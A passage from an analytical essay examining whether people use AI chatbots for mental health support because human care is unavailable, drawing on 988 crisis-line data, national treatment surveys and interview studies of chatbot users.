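The pattern is different at krisenchat, a German service that offers counselling by text message at all hours to children and young adults. According to *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, 34 percent of its users with suicidal thoughts first wrote between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., and 28 percent between 8 p.m. and midnight. Only 11 percent first wrote in the eight hours between midnight and 8 a.m. Users with other worries first wrote at much the same hours, so suicidal users were not especially likely to make first contact at night. These figures leave out later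 conversations, so some users who first wrote during the day may have come back at night.

*Adult female callers' characteristics and mental health status*, a study of women who called a hotline in Hangzhou, China, found that late-night callers had about five times the risk of high-risk behaviour that daytime callers had. But it also reports that women with severe depression or suicidal thoughts tended to call by day. These findings are hard to reconcile unless "high-risk" means something much narrower than having suicidal thoughts.

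### What 988 offers at 3 a.m.

The 988 Lifeline received 15 percent more calls, texts and online chats in March 2026 than a year earlier, and nearly 50 percent more than two years earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

The fullest account of how well 988 works is *Suicide Prevention* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report covers July 2022, when 988 launched, to September 2025.

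| | Calls | Texts | Online chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Share answered, by month | About 83% at the start, 90% at the end | 82% to 100% | 70% to 99% |
| Average wait, by month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

A typical caller reaches a person in well under a minute. Texting and chatting, which are more like using a chatbot, are less dependable. In the worst month, the average texter waited more than 12 minutes. Officials blamed the long waits in June and July 2024 on a jump in texts and chats.

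About one call in ten to 988 ends before a counsellor answers. Some callers give up waiting, but others change their minds, lose their privacy or get cut off, according to the 988 Lifeline's *988 In State KPI Report* (2024). KFF's *Demand for 988 Continues to Grow at Third Anniversary* reports that 30 percent of contacts ended before a counsellor answered in the period before 988 replaced the older ten-digit number.

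None of these figures is specific to the night. GAO analysed monthly totals, and according to the Lifeline's own report, waits may differ by time of day. A low monthly average could therefore hide long waits at night. Suppose that 10 percent of answered calls come in the small hours and wait three minutes on average, while the other 90 percent wait 20 seconds. The overall average would be 36 seconds, which is within the range that GAO found. There is no evidence that night callers wait three minutes, but the published averages can't rule it out. The organisation that runs the network collects data continuously and gives states near-real-time dashboards, so it could presumably publish waits by hour.

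988 first sends a call to a crisis centre near the caller. If nobody there answers within two minutes, the call goes to a national backup centre. The limit for texts and chats is five minutes. In September 2025, 12 states and territories had no local text or chat service, and some of the others did not run theirs around the clock. A person who texts from one of these places at 3 a.m. should still reach a counsellor, but probably one in another state who knows little about local clinics.

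Some alarming figures are less serious than they look because of this system. In September 2025, local centres in the worst-performing state answered only 57 percent of calls, but many of the rest would have gone to the backup centres. Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* (2026) reports that Georgia ranked near the bottom in December 2025 for keeping calls in the state. Sending calls out of state is more of a problem for follow-up care than for getting an answer.

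The backup centres work only in English. A Spanish speaker who chooses the Spanish service stays in its queue however long it takes.

Night work is also hard to staff. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed had trouble finding or keeping counsellors. The reasons included stress, low pay and round-the-clock hours. One state said that without federal money it would have to shorten its centre's hours and phase out texts and chats.

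### The line that closed for 14 months

The largest recent change to 988 affected young LGBTQ+ people. From September 2022, they could reach specially trained counsellors by pressing 3 or texting a keyword. In June 2025, its last full month, the service received 69,571 contacts, about 8 percent of the 988 total. The Trump administration closed it on 17 July 2025. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line* (2026) notes that use was rising at the time.

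The administration said the money had run out. Congress then directed it to spend $33 million on services for LGBTQ+ youth (Shastri, *988's LGBTQ+ hotline to relaunch this year*, 2026). In June it was still unclear whether the Trevor Project, the charity that had handled most of the contacts, could take part in the relaunch. The service resumed on 30 September 2026 (Congressional Equality Caucus, *CEC Celebrates Return of 988’s Specialized Services for LGBTQI+ Youth in Crisis*, 2026).

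During those 14 months, a gay teenager could still call 988 and speak to an ordinary counsellor. The closure created an access gap only if an ordinary counsellor was not good enough for him. A teenager who had not told his family he was gay might well have felt that way. No survey seems to have measured whether LGBTQ+ teenagers wrote to chatbots more after July 2025.

In its worst month before it closed, the special service answered about 62 percent of calls and 33 percent of chats. Other centres answered some of the rest, because 988 passed contacts to them after a wait.

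### Help that comes to the door, and hospitals

Many places have mobile crisis teams, usually a mental health worker and a colleague who visit the person at home or in the street. A crisis counsellor can often arrange a visit when a conversation isn't enough. KFF reports that use of these teams has risen since 2022, as has use of crisis stabilisation services, where people can stay briefly instead of going to hospital. In September 2026, the federal government awarded $252 million for 988, suicide prevention and mobile crisis services (Ruder, 2026, *HHS awards $383.4M to strengthen behavioral healthcare*).

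These teams don't work all night everywhere. In its 2023 profiles of state crisis services, NRI, a research institute that works with state mental health agencies, describes Connecticut's services for young people as always open. The state's adult services ran seven days a week but were still "working towards universal overnight coverage". Connecticut is a small, rich state, so overnight cover is probably thinner in many larger and poorer ones. There seems to be no national count of how many teams work at each hour.

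Someone at immediate risk of suicide can get help at an emergency department at 3 a.m., though perhaps after a long wait in a bright, noisy room. Smaller hospitals may have no psychiatrist on site and rely on one by video or telephone.

A person who is upset but in no danger has fewer choices. Some states have warm lines, telephone services for people who want to talk before they reach a crisis. The people who answer have often had mental health problems themselves. NRI mentions one in Delaware. A warm line would suit such a person at 2 a.m., but many people have never heard of them and not all are open then.

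### Missing help, or unused help

In a life-threatening crisis, help is therefore open all night almost everywhere in the United States, but few people use it. *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* estimates that 1.6 percent of Americans, or about 5.4 million people, contacted 988 in 2024, after adjusting for repeat contacts.

In the same year, 14.3 million adults and 2.6 million adolescents seriously thought about suicide, according to federal survey figures that GAO cites. At least two-thirds of these 16.9 million people did not contact 988. The true share must be higher, because this estimate assumes that everyone who contacted 988 was in this group, and many people contact it about something else or on behalf of a friend.

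Unanswered calls can't account for much of the difference, because 988 answers about nine in ten calls. But the 11 million people did not all refuse help they needed. Some had a therapist or a spouse to talk to, and some had thoughts that passed within an hour. Others may not have known about 988, or may have feared that the counsellor would call the police.

For milder distress, whether someone lacks care at night depends on what counts as care. Ruth can call 988 at 2 a.m. if she needs someone to talk to, but she can't reach her own therapist at that hour on any night, and neither can any other patient in the country. Night-time gaps in care therefore look very common if care means a patient's own therapist, and fairly rare if it means someone to talk to. Anyone who says that chatbots fill these gaps should specify which definition they are using.

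### Fifty-three people who used a chatbot in a crisis

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reports on 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, which the study defined as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning. The researchers came from several universities, the charity Mental Health America, and Microsoft, which makes Copilot. They recruited participants through the charity's website and newsletter in May and June 2025. Participants wrote about what happened on the occasion they remembered best and received a $50 gift card.

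The crises varied widely. For 40 percent of respondents, the trigger was a problem with another person, such as a partner's infidelity or a family fight. For 28 percent, an existing condition had got worse, and 25 percent felt generally overwhelmed. Only four people said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. About two-thirds of all respondents had used ChatGPT.

Seventeen respondents (32%) had no professional or peer available at the time, though some, like Ruth, had a regular therapist. Other respondents gave reasons that had little to do with availability, such as fear of being judged or of being a burden.

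The 32 percent comes from only 53 people, so even if they had been a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 45 percent. They were instead readers of a mental health charity's newsletter who had all used a chatbot in a crisis and were willing to spend 45 minutes writing about it. Four in five were satisfied with the conversation, but people whom a chatbot had harmed may have been less willing to take part. The study also excluded people who had called 988 and never thought of using a chatbot.

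All 17 could in principle have called 988. But 52.8 percent of all respondents had never tried a helpline, and only three people said they would often or always be likely to turn to one. The paper gives this as 5.6 percent of those who had used a helpline before, but three is 5.6 percent of all 53 respondents and 12 percent of the roughly 25 who had used one. Most of those who had tried a helpline were still not keen to go back, which suggests that not knowing about helplines isn't the only obstacle.

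One respondent said ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort". This is more a matter of convenience than a lack of access, although the effort of a phone call may be a barrier for someone who can barely get out of bed.

### What they did afterwards

The study puts the share of respondents who took a "positive action" after the conversation at 60 percent:

| What respondents did next | Share |
|---|---|
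| Used a coping technique that the chatbot suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | 0% |

The 60 percent is made up of the 38 percent who went on to get human help, by seeing a professional or talking to a peer, and the 22 percent who tried something like a breathing exercise.

One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge when I couldn't access anything else". After talking to it, they were calm enough to wait and phone their therapist in the morning. But the study has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 38 percent would have called someone without ChatGPT, as people often do the day after a terrible night.

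No respondent contacted a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot recommended one. One grew frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. These accounts fit the low use of 988 in the population and cast doubt on whether a chatbot can deal with a crisis just by giving out a number.

The researchers also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and most of the others advocates for groups such as students, rural people and LGBTQ+ people. Many wanted the chatbot to prepare the user for human contact in small steps, such as asking who might be supportive or helping the user practise what to say. The researchers recommend this approach, together with efforts to make any planned self-harm less likely. The study did not test the approach, though it sounds sensible. The interviewees also tended to see human contact as the goal, which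 is natural for people who provide or promote it.

### The missing question about the hour

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* has no figures on how many of these conversations happened late at night. The questionnaire recorded how many weeks or months ago the crisis was, but not the time of day. Some respondents mentioned or implied the hour, such as one who waited until morning to phone a therapist. Others may have written during the day, while their therapist was with another patient.

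Most of the evidence that the night mattered comes from elsewhere. A clinician told the researchers that crises "don't just happen during therapists' office hours of 9-5", which is true, but the hours outside 9 to 5 include 7 p.m. as well as 3 a.m. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Tubbs and colleagues for the claim that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m. That study counted deaths, not attempts, and the deaths peaked at noon. The rate was highest at night only when calculated among people who were awake. Attempts may follow a different pattern, since *Suicidality and mood* cites several studies in which they were most frequent in the evening and at night.

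People were also recalling events that could be more than six months old, often from one of the worst days of their lives. They might remember that nobody was available when in fact they had not felt able to call anyone. A better study would ask people, within a day or so of the conversation, what time it took place, whom they had tried to reach and whether anyone answered.

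## Judgement, burden and convenience: reasons that more clinics would not remove

The third step in the access-gap argument is that people turn to chatbots because they can't get human care. This doesn't follow from the fact that some users lack care. An uninsured woman may write to ChatGPT about her marriage because therapy costs too much, or because she would never discuss her marriage with a stranger.

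### Three kinds of barrier

One way to sort people's reasons is to ask whether they would see a free therapist next door who had an opening when they felt bad. Denise, who is struggling to find a therapist in her Medicaid plan, would go. Her barrier is supply, which includes price, distance, waiting lists and opening hours. A man might instead stay home because he is ashamed, thinks he should cope alone or once had a doctor who dismissed his concerns. His barrier is willingness. Other people have nothing against the therapist but would still choose ChatGPT for convenience, because typing to it takes ten seconds and they don't have to get dressed.

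Only barriers of supply create an access gap, but they are not always easy to separate from other barriers. Fear of being a burden keeps people from confiding in friends and family, but a therapist is paid to listen, so cheaper therapy might well help them. And a doctor who dismissed a patient may have had too many patients that day, in which case a shortage helped cause the patient's distrust.

### Why people go without treatment

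The best American data on these barriers come from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, runs every year. The survey is not about chatbots, which is an advantage because its respondents have no chatbot habit to justify. More than 60,000 people took part in 2025. Among those who thought they needed mental health treatment but got none, 72.9 percent thought they should have been able to handle the problem on their own (SAMHSA, 2026). Cost came next at 61.4 percent, followed by lack of time (48.3 percent), not being ready to start (47.7 percent) and not knowing how or where to get treatment (44.9 percent).

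The 2024 survey gives a longer list, with 18 reasons, from adults who had a mental illness and felt they needed treatment but didn't get it. SAMHSA does not sort the reasons by kind, so the grouping in this table is a judgement.

| Kind of barrier | Reason for not getting treatment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Thought it would cost too much | 65.2% |
| Supply | Did not know how or where to get treatment | 49.2% |
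| Supply | Could not find a programme or professional they wanted | 45.0% |
| Supply | Insurance would not pay enough | 39.9% |
| Supply | Had no insurance for mental health treatment | 39.1% |
| Supply | Problems with transport, childcare or appointment times | 26.4% |
| Supply | No openings where they wanted to go | 16.5% |
| Unclear | Did not have enough time | 47.9% |
| Willingness | Thought they should handle it on their own | 71.0% |
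| Willingness | Not ready to start | 48.1% |
| Willingness | Did not think treatment would help | 36.9% |
| Willingness | Expected to hear that they needed medication | 34.4% |
| Willingness | Worried about what people would think or say | 26.4% |
| Willingness | Worried about privacy | 23.4% |
| Willingness | Feared commitment to hospital or forced treatment | 19.6% |
| Willingness | Thought no one would care if they got better | 17.5% |
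| Willingness | Thought family, friends or religious group would disapprove | 13.4% |
| Willingness | Feared losing a job, home or children, or something similar | 12.5% |

The percentages add up to 632, so the average person gave more than six reasons. The top two were that they should cope alone (71.0 percent) and that treatment would cost too much (65.2 percent). Those figures add up to 136.2, so at least 36 percent of respondents gave both reasons, which is more than half of everyone who mentioned cost. Cheaper treatment would presumably bring in some of the people who gave both, but the survey can't show how many. At most 29 percent had purely practical reasons, because the rest thought they should cope alone.

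Of the 6.1 million adults who felt they needed treatment, only about 795,000, or 13 percent, had sought it. This may be why only 16.5 percent mentioned a lack of openings, since people don't usually find out that a therapist is full until they call. The other 87 percent were not necessarily unwilling, because someone who knows she can't spend $143 on a session has little reason to phone around.

Young adults are also much more likely to feel an unmet need for treatment. Among adults with a mental illness who received no treatment, 33.5 percent of those aged 18 to 25 thought they needed it, compared with 8.0 percent of those aged 50 and over. Chatbot use for support falls with age in a similar way, but so does every other kind of chatbot use.

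A smaller share cited cost in 2025 than in 2024, but this is not good evidence that cost matters less. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, the agency changed how it estimates mental illness, and a mid-2024 change to the questions means the treatment figures for the two years cannot be compared.

### What users told West Health and Gallup

The federal survey shows why people go without treatment, but not why they open ChatGPT. The largest American source on the second question is a survey of 5,660 adults by Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profit organisations that work on healthcare costs. It ran from 27 October to 22 December 2025, drew on a randomly recruited panel, and had a margin of error of 2.1 points. People without regular internet access answered on paper.

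A quarter of the adults had used AI for health information or advice. Those who had done so in the past 30 days then answered yes or no to 12 possible reasons, which West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) lists in full:

| Reason for using AI for health | Share of recent users |
|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 71% |
| Wanted additional information | 71% |
| Was curious about what AI would say | 67% |
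| Prefers to research alone before seeing a doctor | 59% |
| Prefers to research alone after seeing a doctor | 56% |
| Wanted help outside normal business hours | 42% |
| Didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit | 27% |
| Didn't have time to make an appointment | 21% |
| Felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | 21% |
| Was too embarrassed to talk to a person | 18% |
| Couldn't access a doctor or provider | 16% |
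| Was unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 14% |

The five most common reasons have little to do with a lack of care. Two of them only make sense if the person sees a doctor. The two clearest signs of an access gap, being unable to pay and being unable to reach a provider, are the least common.

Nearly twice as many people didn't want to pay for a visit as couldn't afford one. The first group probably includes most of the second, along with people who had the money but didn't think a question about a rash was worth a copayment. For those who could pay, price is a barrier only as it is for anyone deciding whether to buy something.

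There is some reason to believe people who say they used AI because they couldn't pay for a healthcare visit. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 32 percent of recent users with household incomes under $24,000 gave this reason, compared with 2 percent of those with $180,000 or more. If it were only a respectable excuse, the percentages would differ less by income.

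The bigger difficulty is that the survey covered all health topics. Only 24 percent of recent users had asked about mental health or emotional concerns, while 59 percent had asked about nutrition or exercise and 58 percent about physical symptoms. The survey also counted AI built into web searches, such as Google's summaries, and reading one of those is very different from confiding in someone. Fifty-five percent of recent users had used this kind of AI and 61 percent had used a tool like ChatGPT or Copilot, so some had not used a chatbot at all.

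The reasons of people in distress could therefore differ considerably from the averages. If people who asked about mental health were twice as likely as the others to have been unable to reach a provider, the shares would be about 26 and 13 percent, and the average would still be 16. Embarrassment could also be more common among those who asked about mental health, but West Health's release doesn't report their answers separately.

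### Visits that people skipped

Fourteen percent of recent users said that what the AI told them led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. West Health projects this to about 14 million adults, which is inconsistent with its other figures. It estimates that about 66 million adults have used AI for health. Recent users can't outnumber that group, so 14 percent of them would be at most about 9 million.

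The skipped visits are poor evidence that AI fills a gap in care. These people said they would have gone to a provider, so most of them presumably could have, and they stayed home because of the answer AI gave them. Even 9 million will alarm people who worry about AI replacing doctors, and some of the visits may have been important, though others were probably for a cold.

### "When I'm alone"

Interviews can reveal feelings that a list of 12 reasons leaves out. Researchers at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, have been using interviews, diaries and focus groups to study people who turn to chatbots for companionship and emotional support. The institute's *All the Lonely People* reports that participants, when asked at what point in the day they did this, kept answering "When I'm alone". This included late at night and during insomnia, but also after a work meeting or before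 a date.

People who write to a chatbot when alone may have nobody to talk to, like a man whose friends are all asleep, or may want privacy, like a woman who waits for her husband to leave. In Data & Society's research, being alone was the problem for some participants, while others used the chatbot as a refuge from other people's demands. A clinic could also do little for someone who is nervous ten minutes before a date, however many therapists it had.

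In *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, Vecchione (2025) describes the first round of interviews. Some participants wrote to the chatbot during a crisis, such as a panic attack at 2 a.m., and others out of boredom or ordinary stress. Some used it alongside therapy. Others used it instead, either because of gaps in care (they couldn't afford therapy or couldn't get it) or because they didn't trust therapy.

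Shame was also a theme. One participant didn't want to "burden" loved ones, and another didn't want to be "the friend who's always complaining". Some told the chatbot things they felt uncomfortable sharing even with a therapist. One compared using the chatbot to shining a flashlight on their emotions, and therapy to turning on all the lights. People who feel this way might not want an extra weekly appointment.

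Vecchione also found that participants often thought of the chatbot more as a space than as another person, and some compared using it to keeping a journal. This may help explain how the belief that one should cope alone, so common in the federal survey, could lead someone to ChatGPT. Someone who sees therapy as an admission of defeat might not think of typing into an app as asking for help. The federal survey can't test this idea, but if it is right, chatbots appeal most to some of the people new clinics would be least likely to reach.

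The interviews don't show how common any of these reasons is, because the researchers published no counts and spoke only to people who already used chatbots. They write that some participants would rather have a close friend or see a professional, but "do not feel they can access either". That could describe someone who has phoned nine therapists or someone who is sure that nobody would want to listen. The 53 people who recalled using a chatbot in a crisis gave similarly mixed reasons.

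### Black Americans' use and distrust

Black adults are more likely than white adults to use AI for their mental health. *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts* (Gore, 2026) attributes their use to gaps in access, but also notes their fear of racial bias in the technology. EMARKETER's *Black and Hispanic consumers are more likely to use AI* likewise suggests that greater barriers to ordinary care could be responsible.

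The study behind Gore's article comes from Word In Black, a collaboration of Black news publishers. BlackPressUSA's *Black Community Perspectives on AI in Mental Health*, which draws on the same research, reports that nearly 70 percent of Black adults use ChatGPT. That figure covers tasks from general searches to managing mental health concerns, so it does not measure use for emotional support alone. Many participants, though, turned to chatbots for support with stress and discrimination.

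The sample was probably not representative either. Word In Black had openly invited Black Americans aged 18 and over to take a survey, in a notice that appears in The St. Louis American's *AI and mental health*. If the 70 percent came from that survey, as seems likely, the respondents chose to click on a notice about AI, so their answers can't show how many Black Americans use ChatGPT or that poor access is the cause.

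A small study illustrates how distrust of people might make automated support appealing. *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults* describes online discussions and interviews with 25 Black adults who had experienced depression or anxiety and were not seeking treatment. Participants felt they had few opportunities to talk about their mental health, partly because they worried about racial bias. They liked the idea of an automated text-messaging program that would let them deal with their concerns on their own.

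The participants still wanted people involved, however, through material written by and for Black people and help finding human care for users who were interested. Because the researchers were designing such a program, people who hated the idea might not have signed up. A text-messaging program with prepared content is also very different from ChatGPT.

Whether more clinics would help these participants depends on who works in them. If a Black patient expects white therapists to misjudge him, another clinic staffed by white therapists would not help him, but a Black therapist with an opening might. His distrust then partly reflects a shortage of providers he would trust, which a count of providers per county would not show.

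Many Black Americans distrust AI as well as healthcare providers, so distrust of providers doesn't by itself explain the appeal of chatbots. Brookings' *Beyond the blank slate* discusses a survey of Black women in which 67 percent believed that AI is used to spy on people, 69 percent said it does not make them feel safe, and 6 percent thought organisations use it ethically. The two kinds of distrust can also combine. One concern in *Promise or Peril?* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026) was having to trust healthcare providers to use AI fairly.

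In the West Health survey, 34 percent of recent users of all races distrusted the health information they got from AI, and only 4 percent strongly trusted it. An answer that is free and takes ten seconds can be worth reading even if it isn't very trustworthy.

Discrimination may also give people more reasons to seek support. NC State University's *Study Finds Online Racism Associated With Black Young Adults* reports that Black young adults who experienced a lot of racism online were more likely to use digital mental health tools, whether or not they had clinically significant anxiety or depression. It seems plausible that the racism led them to use the tools, but people who spend more time online would also see more racism and come across more apps. The tools were also not limited to chatbots.

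### Why stated reasons are weak evidence of cause

Respondents to the surveys could give as many reasons as they liked. West Health's 12 percentages add up to 483, so the average recent user said yes to nearly five reasons. A user who was curious, in a hurry and short of money counts toward all three, even if she would have asked the same question with plenty of money.

Asking people to rank their reasons avoids some of this problem. Bernaerts and colleagues asked Belgian chatbot users to do this, and most participants in both samples put constant availability and accessibility at the top. The students also valued anonymity, while the members of the public valued feeling well supported. But "availability" can mean either that clinics are closed or that a phone is close at hand, and the ranking doesn't separate the two.

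The word "quickly" is ambiguous in the same way. A person with a racing heart at 3 a.m. and no doctor to call wants answers quickly, and so does a person at 2 p.m. who can't be bothered to wait on hold, but only the first has a gap in care. The wish for speed that topped the list in KFF's poll could also come from either kind of person.

The reasons people give afterwards for using a chatbot may also differ from what moved them. Many users open ChatGPT out of habit and may not have considered any alternative. When a survey asks them about it weeks later, they will pick a sensible reason from its list. Cost is easier to admit to than shame, so surveys probably understate embarrassment. Surveys can also miss reasons they don't list. West Health did not offer fear of burdening others as a reason, even though it came up in the interviews.

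Finally, users' reasons need to be compared with the circumstances of people who don't use AI. Sixteen percent of recent users couldn't access a provider. If 16 percent of comparable non-users couldn't either, lack of a provider would not explain why one group turned to AI and the other didn't. Researchers could avoid all of these problems with an experiment that offers free therapy to a random half of a group of chatbot users and uses their logs to check whether they write to the chatbot less than the other half. A large drop would show that the supply of therapy affects chatbot use, whatever the users believed.

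### How much of the claim survives

If a gap in care means only being unable to pay or unable to reach a provider, between 16 and 30 percent of West Health's recent users had one, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The two most similar reasons in KFF's poll gave a range of 19 to 37 percent. The agreement between these ranges is fairly reassuring because the surveys used different wording and KFF counted only major reasons.

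Adding the people who wanted help outside business hours raises the West Health range to between 42 and 72 percent. Whether a gap in care plays a part for most users or only a minority therefore depends largely on whether wanting help after hours counts as a gap. Many people with a question at 8 p.m. could have waited until morning without harm, so counting all of them seems too generous. But leaving out the whole group would exclude the participant who had a panic attack at 2 a.m., and the argument is about people in that situation.

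Some people therefore use chatbots because they can't get human care, and they are too numerous to dismiss, but we can't say the same of users in general. Lack of access to care may well be more common among people who write about their feelings than in these surveys, but so may shame, and the same person often has both. A therapist would remove Denise's main obstacle, but might change nothing for a man who can't afford therapy and also believes he should cope alone, even though he would truthfully tick "cost" on a survey.

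## What a chatbot conversation replaces: a therapist, a friend, a crisis line or nothing

The last step in the access-gap argument, that users would have had little or no support without the chatbot, doesn't follow from what care they have. A woman with no therapist might have phoned her sister instead. Even users who have a therapist might have lain awake and told nobody.

### Substitute, supplement and bridge

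A chatbot conversation is a substitute if it replaces contact the person would otherwise have had with another person. It is a bridge if it leads to human contact that would not have happened without it. It is a supplement if the person's human contacts are the same either way. Supplements include the conversations of a man who tells his wife about his worries every evening regardless and those of a man who talks to nobody whether or not he has ChatGPT, but the claim that users would otherwise have had nothing fits only the second man.

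The same conversation can replace human contact and also lead to it. Ruth might talk to ChatGPT at 2 a.m. instead of her friend, and that conversation might persuade her to phone her brother the next day.

Suppose that 100 conversations divide up as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Effect of the conversation | Conversations | Human contacts without the chatbot | Human contacts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
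| Replaces a human contact | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Changes nothing; the person talks to someone anyway | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Changes nothing; the person talks to nobody either way | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Leads to a new human contact | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 45 |

Human contacts rise by 5 overall, even though the chatbot replaces 10. Someone could therefore truthfully report either that chatbots displace human support or that they increase it.

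In this example, the last step of the argument holds for the 60 of 100 conversations in which the person would otherwise have talked to nobody. A survey that asked only what people did next would find that 45 went on to talk to someone, but the chatbot caused only 15 of those contacts. KFF's finding that 42 percent of users followed up with a professional likewise doesn't show how many did so because of the chatbot.

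The total also gives every contact equal weight. If the 10 lost contacts were therapy sessions and the 15 new ones were texts to a cousin, the users could be worse off.

### Therapists

The October 2025 survey by Ueda and colleagues includes the most direct question about therapists. Of the 638 people who used AI for their mental health every week, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers asked those 511 whether they had seen professionals less, about as often or more since they began using AI for the same purpose.

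| Group | People | Less | Same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who had ever seen a professional | 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Seeing one now | 172 | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Other weekly AI users | 428 | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| No close friend to confide in | 66 | 36% | 59% | 5% |

Twice as many people reported a fall as a rise, but chatbots may not be the reason. People often leave therapy because they feel better, move house or run out of money, and anyone whose treatment happened to end after they first tried ChatGPT could truthfully answer "less". To judge the 28 percent, we would need to know how many similar people who don't use AI also cut back over the same period, and the researchers asked only AI users.

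The contrast between current and former clients partly results from how the groups are defined, because anyone who gave up therapy altogether is a former client, while someone who started after using AI is probably a current one. Still, among people now in care, 44 saw professionals more often and 27 less often, so there is little sign that AI use is leading them to see professionals less.

The other 127 weekly users had never seen a professional, so they had no visits to cut back, but AI may have kept some of them from ever going. The question does not measure that effect either.

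Half of the heavy users saw professionals less. This group is more likely than others to have had suicidal thoughts, so it would be serious if AI had caused the drop. But losing professional care could also lead to heavy use. A man who loses his therapist when his insurance changes, for example, may start writing to ChatGPT for hours as a result.

Ueda and colleagues also compared people's attitudes to help from human professionals and from AI. They gave a random half of the sample a scenario about a mental health concern and the other half one about suicidal thoughts. Respondents rated both kinds of help on nine pairs of adjectives, such as useless or useful. On a seven-point scale, they rated humans 1.7 points higher than AI for a mental health concern and 2.0 points higher for suicidal thoughts.

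Heavy users rated AI and humans about equally for a mental health concern (5.6 and 5.3), but they still preferred humans for suicidal thoughts. AI users thought more highly of AI than non-users did and just as highly of human counsellors, so dislike of therapists doesn't seem to set them apart. But people can't always act on their preferences. Someone may consider a therapist far better than ChatGPT and still have no way to see one, in which case the chatbot isn't replacing a therapist.

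A British survey that the polling company Yonder ran for Mind found that 60 percent used chatbots "instead of formal support" such as a family doctor or counselling. This is presumably 60 percent of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health. Mind gives three reasons as shares of this 60 percent: 31 percent preferred AI, 18 percent could not access formal support, and 11 percent said the existing options did not meet their needs. But these add up to exactly 60, so they are more likely to be shares of everyone who answered. If so, about half of the people who used AI instead of formal support preferred it, and three in ten could not access formal support.

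"Instead of" therefore covers very different cases. The chatbot did not replace formal support for people who couldn't get it. Even those who preferred AI may never have intended to see a doctor. The 14 percent of recent AI users who told West Health they had skipped a visit are a better example of substitution, though those visits could have been for any physical or mental health problem.

Replacing a therapist with a chatbot may also leave the total amount of therapy unchanged. If a client leaves because ChatGPT seems good enough and the therapist has a waiting list, someone from the list gets the slot and the human contact that comes with it. The therapist would see fewer people overall only if the slot stayed empty.

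Many people use both a chatbot and a therapist. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 73 Belgian students, of whom 42 were or had been in treatment, and some students described the chatbot as an addition to professional help. Thirty-five of the 42 had not told their therapist about it, though half of the 42 were no longer in treatment and some may have started using chatbots only after it ended. A therapist who doesn't know about the conversations can't correct bad advice from them, and won't know whether a client has started taking difficult subjects to ChatGPT instead.

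### Friends and family

Most of us turn to friends and family first, so a chatbot has more chances to replace them than to replace a therapist. In a study of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, 34.1 percent had at some point used generative AI for help with psychological problems, and 27 percent had done so in the past month, according to 24 Kanal's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026).

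Of those who had turned to AI, 58.4 percent said they could use it at any time, 49.6 percent felt less judged than by people, and 35.9 percent said it cost less than therapy. The 34.1 percent can't be compared directly with RAND's 24.1 percent, which is for people aged 18 to 21, because the two surveys cover different ages. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news outlet, presents the difference as a rise since 2025.

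Recent users had 2.29 times the adjusted odds of clinically significant symptoms of depression, and 1.88 times the odds for anxiety. They were also 50 percent more likely to turn to friends and 63 percent more likely to turn to family. These last two figures are probably differences in odds, so the differences in the share of people would be smaller. If 60 percent of non-users turned to friends, for example, odds 50 percent higher would mean 69 percent of users did. The researchers found no statistically significant link between chatbot use and seeking professional help.

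It is tempting to conclude that chatbots add to conversations with friends and family and have no effect on visits to therapists. The study can't establish either, because the people who use chatbots were different to begin with. Here is an invented example:

| | Talks with friends per month, without a chatbot | Talks with friends per month, as things are |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed young adult who uses a chatbot | 10 | 7 |
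| Contented young adult who doesn't | 4 | 4 |

A survey would record only the last column and find that the chatbot user talks to friends more, even though the chatbot has replaced three of her ten conversations. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer that chatbots replace friends when they don't. If chatbots appealed mainly to people with few friends, users would talk to friends less than non-users do for that reason alone.

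The result for professional help is also ambiguous. Users had more symptoms, so we would expect more of them to seek treatment. If they didn't, the chatbot may have kept some of them from seeking it, or they may have turned to the chatbot because they couldn't get treatment.

Or the survey may have been too small to detect a link. Suppose 22 percent of non-users have significant depressive symptoms, which would imply that 39 percent of users do. If 30 percent of people with symptoms and 10 percent of people without them seek professional help, then about 18 percent of users and 14 percent of non-users would seek it. A survey with about 400 recent users would often miss a difference that small. McBain and colleagues and Ueda and colleagues did find that people in contact with care use chatbots more, so the lack of a link here is not settled.

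Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3 percent of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental health support. Sandle similarly reports that AI is supplementing other help rather than replacing it. If the evidence for this is that these teenagers also talk to other people, it has the same weakness as the American study.

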